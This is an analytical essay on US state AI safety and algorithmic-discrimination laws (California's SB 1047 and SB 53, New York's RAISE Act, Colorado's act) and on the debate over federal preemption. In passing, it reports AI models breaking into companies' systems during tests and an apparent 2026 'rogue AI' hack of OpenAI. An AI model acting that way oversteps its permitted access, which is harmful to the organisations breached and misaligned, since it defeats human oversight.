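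The coalition also called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties, which is still true as far as is publicly known. Two weeks earlier, Wiener had pointed out to Lofgren that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with mass-casualty weapons as a potential threat from their models. The coalition's letter also cited research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. That conclusion poorly predicted the next two years, when models broke into real companies' systems during tests.

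The two sides also disagreed about the $100 million threshold. In August the coalition said that nobody could determine an "average market price" for cloud computing because large customers negotiate private discounts, but the bill accepted the developer's own reasonable estimate. The June letter made the stronger argument that computing gets cheaper. If prices halve in a year, a competitor can train a model as powerful as a $150 million one for $75 million a year later and escape the law. This is a flaw, but the legislature could have fixed it by dropping the cost test.

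Opponents predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener answered that people had wrongly predicted the same about the state's privacy law, and that moving would not help because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Lofgren, in a letter for the House Science Committee Democrats, wrote that companies might instead stay but not release some models in California. Meta had recently withheld its advanced multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, from Europe.

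The June letter also warned that the bill would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier. Wiener pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only models still in the developer's possession. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that critics such as Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still expected the bill to damage innovation. They had some reason for concern, because a developer had to consider how others might modify its model but could not undo those modifications after publishing the weights.

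SB 1047 fits poorly with the theory of regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came round to it after amendments.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

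R Street's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* praised the veto the next day. It agreed with Newsom that the threshold was badly chosen, that regulators should look at how people use a system, and that the bill could hold back innovation. But Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", called for proactive guardrails, and said California might well need to act alone if Congress did not. The article quoted his message four times but left these passages out. His remark about small models also points toward a broader law than SB 1047, while R Street wanted a narrower one.

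In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. These criticisms are less contradictory than they sound, because a threshold based on model size can include harmless uses of a large model and miss a dangerous small one.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom convened a group of experts. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how Wiener used the group's recommendations in July 2025 to turn another bill, SB 53, into a disclosure bill. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the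 state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audit, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it.

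New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with fines of $1 million and $3 million. The signed law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The AI Law Tracker lists the act's effective date as January 1, 2027.

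R Street's case against SB 1047 applies only in part to these laws. They still single out developers by computing power, regardless of how people use the models, which conflicts with R Street's principle that the law should address outcomes, not capabilities. R Street's objections to compulsory audits and to liability for other people's misuse no longer apply. By June 2026 Thierer was also asking Congress for a statute on frontier model safety, so part of the remaining disagreement is over whether Congress or the states should write such a law.

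Supporters of stronger rules can point to a gap in SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026, and that Wiener called this a mistake. One likely reason is that SB 53's definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the hack, because it required a report when a model did something on its own that no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

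California has since restored part of what it removed. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that in 2026 the state adopted laws setting what the governor's office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. The state is still deciding how to implement SB 53, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to influence AI policy well beyond California.

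### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, schooling, health care or essential government services. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the law's main duties. If an employer used such a system to screen applicants, both the employer and the system's developer had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The employer also needed a risk-management program and regular impact assessments. It had to tell applicants about the system and let those who were rejected correct their data and appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

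Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session that summer they only postponed the law to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 xAI challenged it in federal court. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on April 27, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state, according to Enterprise DNA, a business technology site.

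On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original law never took effect. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments and sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Businesses must still disclose when an automated system materially influences an important decision. If the decision is unfavorable, they must explain the system's role and let the person request corrections to wrong data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the law does not exempt small businesses or nonprofits.

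The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state held a hearing on draft rules in October, but enforcement was still suspended because of xAI's lawsuit.

Thierer argues in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation* that the state rushed its law and left legislators struggling to fix their own mistakes. The history supports much of this. The governor had doubts about the law when signing it, and legislators needed two years to agree on a narrower one. The draft rules for the replacement show how hard such a law is to write. They presume that software influenced a decision whenever a reviewer looked at its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology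 Act* that this presumption would apply even when the reviewer had reached that result independently.

The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), regrets that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. Because the original law never operated, its history shows only that those requirements lacked enough political support to survive, not that they would have failed. Thierer's main alternative is existing civil rights law, but a rejected applicant who does not know that software was involved is unlikely to sue over its use. The new law keeps the notices and explanations that would help applicants find out, but drops the testing that might have found the bias earlier.

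R Street welcomed two other defeats for this kind of law in 2025. In March, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's. In June, Texas enacted a much narrower version of a bill that had also started out like Colorado's. The final law drops most of the duties on private businesses and mainly forbids deliberate abuses, such as using AI with the intent to discriminate.

### What happened after the predictions

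After the SB 1047 veto, R Street hoped that states would not copy California's approach to frontier models and expected them to follow Colorado instead. Legislators did introduce bills like Colorado's, but the laws that passed largely did not match R Street's expectations. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier-model laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), while Colorado had repealed its own law. States regulated frontier models despite R Street's objections, but the laws were much weaker than SB 1047, so R Street got much of what it wanted on strictness.

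No good evidence shows what any of these laws has cost. SB 1047 and Colorado's first law never took effect, and New York's law and Colorado's replacement are not yet in effect. Crenshaw complained in October 2026 that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, a fair criticism of a state about to enforce new rules. The closest measured comparison is the loss of apps after Europe's privacy law. It is more relevant to Colorado, where the rules reach small businesses, than to SB 53.

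There is also no good evidence that SB 53 has driven a major AI developer out of California. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. But SB 53 is far less demanding than SB 1047, the bill that prompted the warnings, so their staying is little evidence of what SB 1047 would have done. Nor has anyone shown that a state AI law of either kind has prevented a serious harm. This would be hard to show for SB 53 even if it were true, because if having to publish its safety plans makes a developer more careful, the accidents it avoids can't be counted.

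## The case for federal preemption of state AI laws

R Street would rather have Congress block state AI laws than fight them one legislature at a time. Congress could do this with a single preemption statute, which could take several forms. A moratorium forbids states to regulate AI for a set period without replacing their rules with federal ones. A federal standard sets national rules and bars states from adding to them. A federal floor sets national rules but lets states go further, overriding only weaker state laws. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, California could still demand a report within 24 hours under a floor, but not under a federal standard. Under a moratorium, developers would have no AI-specific deadline unless Congress separately wrote one.

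R Street has backed both a moratorium on state AI laws and a federal standard. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, submitted as comments to a House working group, Thierer (2025) called comprehensive preemption the best outcome but doubted that Congress could agree on the contents of a national framework, so he proposed a moratorium instead. By September 2025 he was telling Congress that either approach would be acceptable. R Street has shown little enthusiasm for federal minimum standards, and in June 2026 it listed new federal "regulatory floors" among the faults of a proposed deal.

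### The argument for one national market

Thierer begins with the fact that AI services cross state lines. A company in one state offers the same model to customers in every other state, so a state's rule about how the company builds the model affects people who never voted for the rule. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, told a House Judiciary subcommittee that courts may strike down state laws whose costs to interstate commerce substantially outweigh their local benefits, but urged Congress not to wait for them. Court challenges are uncertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

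Congress clearly has the power to regulate interstate commerce. Whether it should use that power to preempt state AI laws is a separate question, because Congress leaves some very large interstate businesses, such as insurance, for the states to regulate. R Street's early flagship publication graded the states on how well they regulated insurance.

Supporters of preemption also point to the number of AI bills. Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, and Thierer reported in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in a little over four months, almost eight a day. Thierer put the total for all of 2024 at 743. By November 2025, the R Street Institute (2025) was citing more than 1,100 proposals.

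These figures count bills introduced, including some in Congress, and R Street concedes that the state and local proposals are not all equally problematic. Most of the bills never become law. When Thierer told the subcommittee in September that more than 1,000 bills were "already pending", most state legislatures had finished their sessions for the year. R Street counts enacted laws for health care, where 47 states had introduced over 250 AI bills by October 2025 and 21 states had enacted 33 of them, about one in eight. If the same share of all 1,100 proposals passed, about 145 would become law. That is a rough guess from one sector, but it is a better guide to what companies must obey than the number of proposals.

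Thierer argues that state AI laws hurt small firms most, because learning a new law costs a startup about as much as it costs a large company. If each of 20 state laws required $50,000 in legal work, the $1 million total would be 20% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 million and 0.01% for one that takes in $10 billion. States also define "high-risk", "developer" and "deployer" differently, which adds to the work.

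This argument is much stronger against laws like Colorado's than against frontier-model laws like SB 53, which largely exempt small companies. In the R Street Q&A *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) nevertheless used New York's RAISE Act to illustrate costs that add up for "smaller labs and startups". The bill that New York's legislature passed the month the Q&A was published covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models.

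Thierer also objects that the strictest large state ends up governing everyone. He called this the "Sacramento Effect" in his May 2025 House testimony (*Adam Thierer Testimony*). A company that cannot easily build a separate product for California will follow California's rules everywhere, so a state that wanted lighter regulation will not get it in practice.

This complaint is in tension with the complaint about the patchwork. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they have only one set to learn, however strict. A patchwork costs companies the most when obeying one state's law does not satisfy another's. State laws on frontier models have become more similar, since Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's act closer to California's SB 53. That reduces the patchwork, but it gives Thierer more reason to say that California is making policy for the whole country.

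### Does the internet precedent fit?

Finally, Thierer argues from history that Congress should treat AI as it treated the internet. He says that Congress and the Clinton administration let the internet grow without a federal internet bureau or 50 state computer commissions, and that American companies came to lead the world. By 2022 the digital economy produced $2.6 trillion of value added, about a tenth of gross domestic product.

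Congress limited the states in the 1990s, but on narrow subjects. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce and new taxes on internet access, at first for three years. States could still regulate online business in other ways. California began requiring companies to notify people of data breaches in 2003, and the industry kept growing. Frazier and Thierer also cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but their claim that Congress overrode state policies without substituting a new regulatory regime is wrong for telecommunications. The act gave the Federal Communications Commission detailed authority over how telephone companies shared their networks with competitors, and it preserved many state consumer protection and safety rules.

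In R Street's other precedents, the federal government also kept a safety regulator with the power to refuse permission, which is the arrangement R Street opposes for AI. Congress barred states from regulating air fares and routes in 1978, but federal officials kept certifying aircraft. States may not add their own requirements for medical devices because the Food and Drug Administration already regulates them. A 2004 law limited federal safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft, but operators still needed a federal license to launch. These precedents therefore support a federal standard better than they support a moratorium with no federal rule.

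### The learning period moratorium of 2025

Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. It would give new products room to develop and officials time to find out which problems needed rules. As he described it in April 2025, the pause would apply to new federal regulations as well as state ones.

The version of the moratorium that the House of Representatives passed on May 22, 2025, as part of a large budget bill, restricted states and localities but left Congress and federal agencies free to regulate. Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes the provision, section 43201. It barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because it barred enforcement, it also covered existing laws.

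States could still remove obstacles to AI, speed up permits for it, and enforce any law that treated AI the same way as other systems doing comparable work. A state could have sued an employer whose hiring software discriminated by race, because its civil rights law applied to every employer, but it could not have required that employer to write an impact assessment only because the software used AI.

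R Street was less clear about what new laws a state could pass. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination laws "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium listed automated decision systems among the things states could not regulate. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer welcomed its block on "backdoor AI regulation" through new rules on those systems. A legislator who followed Frazier and Thierer's suggestion could have written the kind of law that Thierer said the moratorium would block.

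Critics called the proposal preemption without protection. Frazier and Thierer replied that all existing legal remedies would remain and that Congress could add federal rules whenever it chose. A New York state senator responded directly to them in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, arguing that everyone knew Congress was unlikely to pass a strong law and that the same light-touch approach had already failed the public on social media.

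The argument that existing law already covers AI harms is weakest for the largest models, because no general statute required developers to publish safety plans or report dangerous behavior before someone was hurt. The House provision's ten-year pause would have made SB 53's incident-reporting rules unenforceable until 2035, removing one of the few sources of information that could show whether rules were needed. The spaceflight law that Thierer cites as a model was more flexible because it let regulators act on a design that had caused a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. The House provision made no such exception, so Congress would have had to pass another law to end the pause early.

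Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with more exemptions, and Thierer endorsed the compromise. Blackburn then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

### The executive order of December 2025

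Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. The R Street Institute urged Congress to include a pause of several years on state AI laws, this time combined with federal measures on matters such as model safety and children's use of chatbots. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

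The privacy group EPIC opposed each step. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and EPIC told the commission that it could not preempt them either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Butler is right about the president, because a state law stays in force until a court blocks it, the state changes it or Congress overrides it. The order can still pressure states through lawsuits and lost grants. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on the federal challenge, but its governor had wanted changes since 2024, so it is hard to say how much the pressure contributed.

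R Street largely agrees with EPIC about who should decide. Before the order, it had mentioned lawsuits and grant conditions as tools the White House could use, but said the best solution was for Congress to do its constitutional job rather than leave the matter to this or later administrations. In January 2026, Thierer joined business and free-market groups in signing Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026).

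### Limited government and the states

It may seem odd for an institute devoted to limited government to ask the federal government to overrule 50 elected legislatures. The New York senator accused Frazier of skipping over states' rights and warned that if the federal government decides AI policy, whichever party controls it will make all the rules. Some conservatives agree, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026.

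R Street argues that federalism is different from states' rights. The framers gave Congress power over interstate commerce because the states had put up ruinous trade barriers under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. On this view, limiting government sometimes means using one level of government to restrain another. The argument is consistent, but it depends on the federal government regulating more lightly than the states. In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which no state had ever done. A developer who fears arbitrary power therefore has some reason to want more than one government regulating AI.

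Thierer proposes that the federal government regulate how companies develop AI, while states punish harmful uses under general law and keep control of AI in their own policing, schools and elections. He says Congress should expressly preempt state rules for frontier models, partly because state officials lack access to classified intelligence about the dangers. That is one of his better arguments, but it applies to testing models for weapons and hacking skills much more than to checking whether a landlord's software discriminates.

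The moratorium also raised a constitutional problem. Just Security argued that it was probably invalid under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. In a 2018 case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order states to refrain from passing laws. To preempt state law, Congress must regulate private parties, for example by giving them a federal right. The Court read the airline law as giving airlines a right to set fares subject only to federal limits. Defenders could have read the AI moratorium as giving developers a similar right, but its text addressed the states and contained no federal rule for anyone else. A federal standard would avoid most of this problem.

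Opponents of preemption, as the Carnegie Endowment described them in September 2025, think AI is changing so fast that trying different policies is worth more than uniformity. They also argue that states already regulate many of the fields where people use AI. Thierer replies that the states are poor laboratories when one or two large ones set the rule for the rest. Yet the main federal bill of 2026 drew on a law from one of those large states, California's SB 53, using the same revenue threshold and maximum fine and similar disclosure duties. R Street's support for preemption seems inconsistent with its commitment to trial and error, because preemption would end the state experiments that produced the federal draft.

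### The Great American AI Act and the online safety trade

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it would also have required frontier developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, publish a safety report before deploying each new model, and report incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department. Private auditors licensed by the center would have checked the developers.

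Much of this matches what Thierer had asked for nine months earlier. He wanted Congress to preempt state frontier rules and put the center in charge of frontier safety, and he was open to federal transparency requirements. But the draft's compulsory audits conflict with the position R Street took in California, where it fought such audits. The industry group NetChoice attacked the draft's audits as a threat to trade secrets.

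Critics on the other side objected to the preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it. The objection is serious because Bullock wants a federal law and likes most of this one.

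A week after the draft came out, R Street opposed a different deal, even though it strongly favored preemption. Press reports said the White House was considering federal preemption in exchange for technology companies' support for several online safety bills. One was the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to guard minors against harms such as anxiety and depression. Another would make app stores verify every user's age. In R Street's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills is a Bad Deal* (2026), Josh Withrow and Thierer argued that these bills would violate free speech and privacy. They also expected little in return, because the deal might produce "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state AI laws standing and allow many more while adding federal mandates.

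### From a ceiling toward a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce their general laws. The Foundation for American Innovation noted in a favorable analysis that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would preempt state laws immediately while the audit system would take years to build, and that the preemption had no end date.

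Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and on November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. R Street had little reason to welcome this, because California could continue to exceed the federal minimum and companies would have to follow both laws. It would also be difficult to decide which state laws were "more protective" when one state requires more frequent audits and another requires faster reports.

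The day after the midterms, Thierer predicted in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that a Democratic Congress would prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House on a comprehensive law. He expected the patchwork of state laws to grow, especially with laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing. Londono was more hopeful in the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026). He reasoned that because any bill must survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation, Congress and the president might settle on a modest law.

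Thierer's forecast about the states could come true even if Londono is right about Congress. The FRONTIER Act would leave most state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and pricing in place, because it preempts only a few duties of AI developers. A compromise modest enough for both parties to accept would probably leave those subjects to the states as well.
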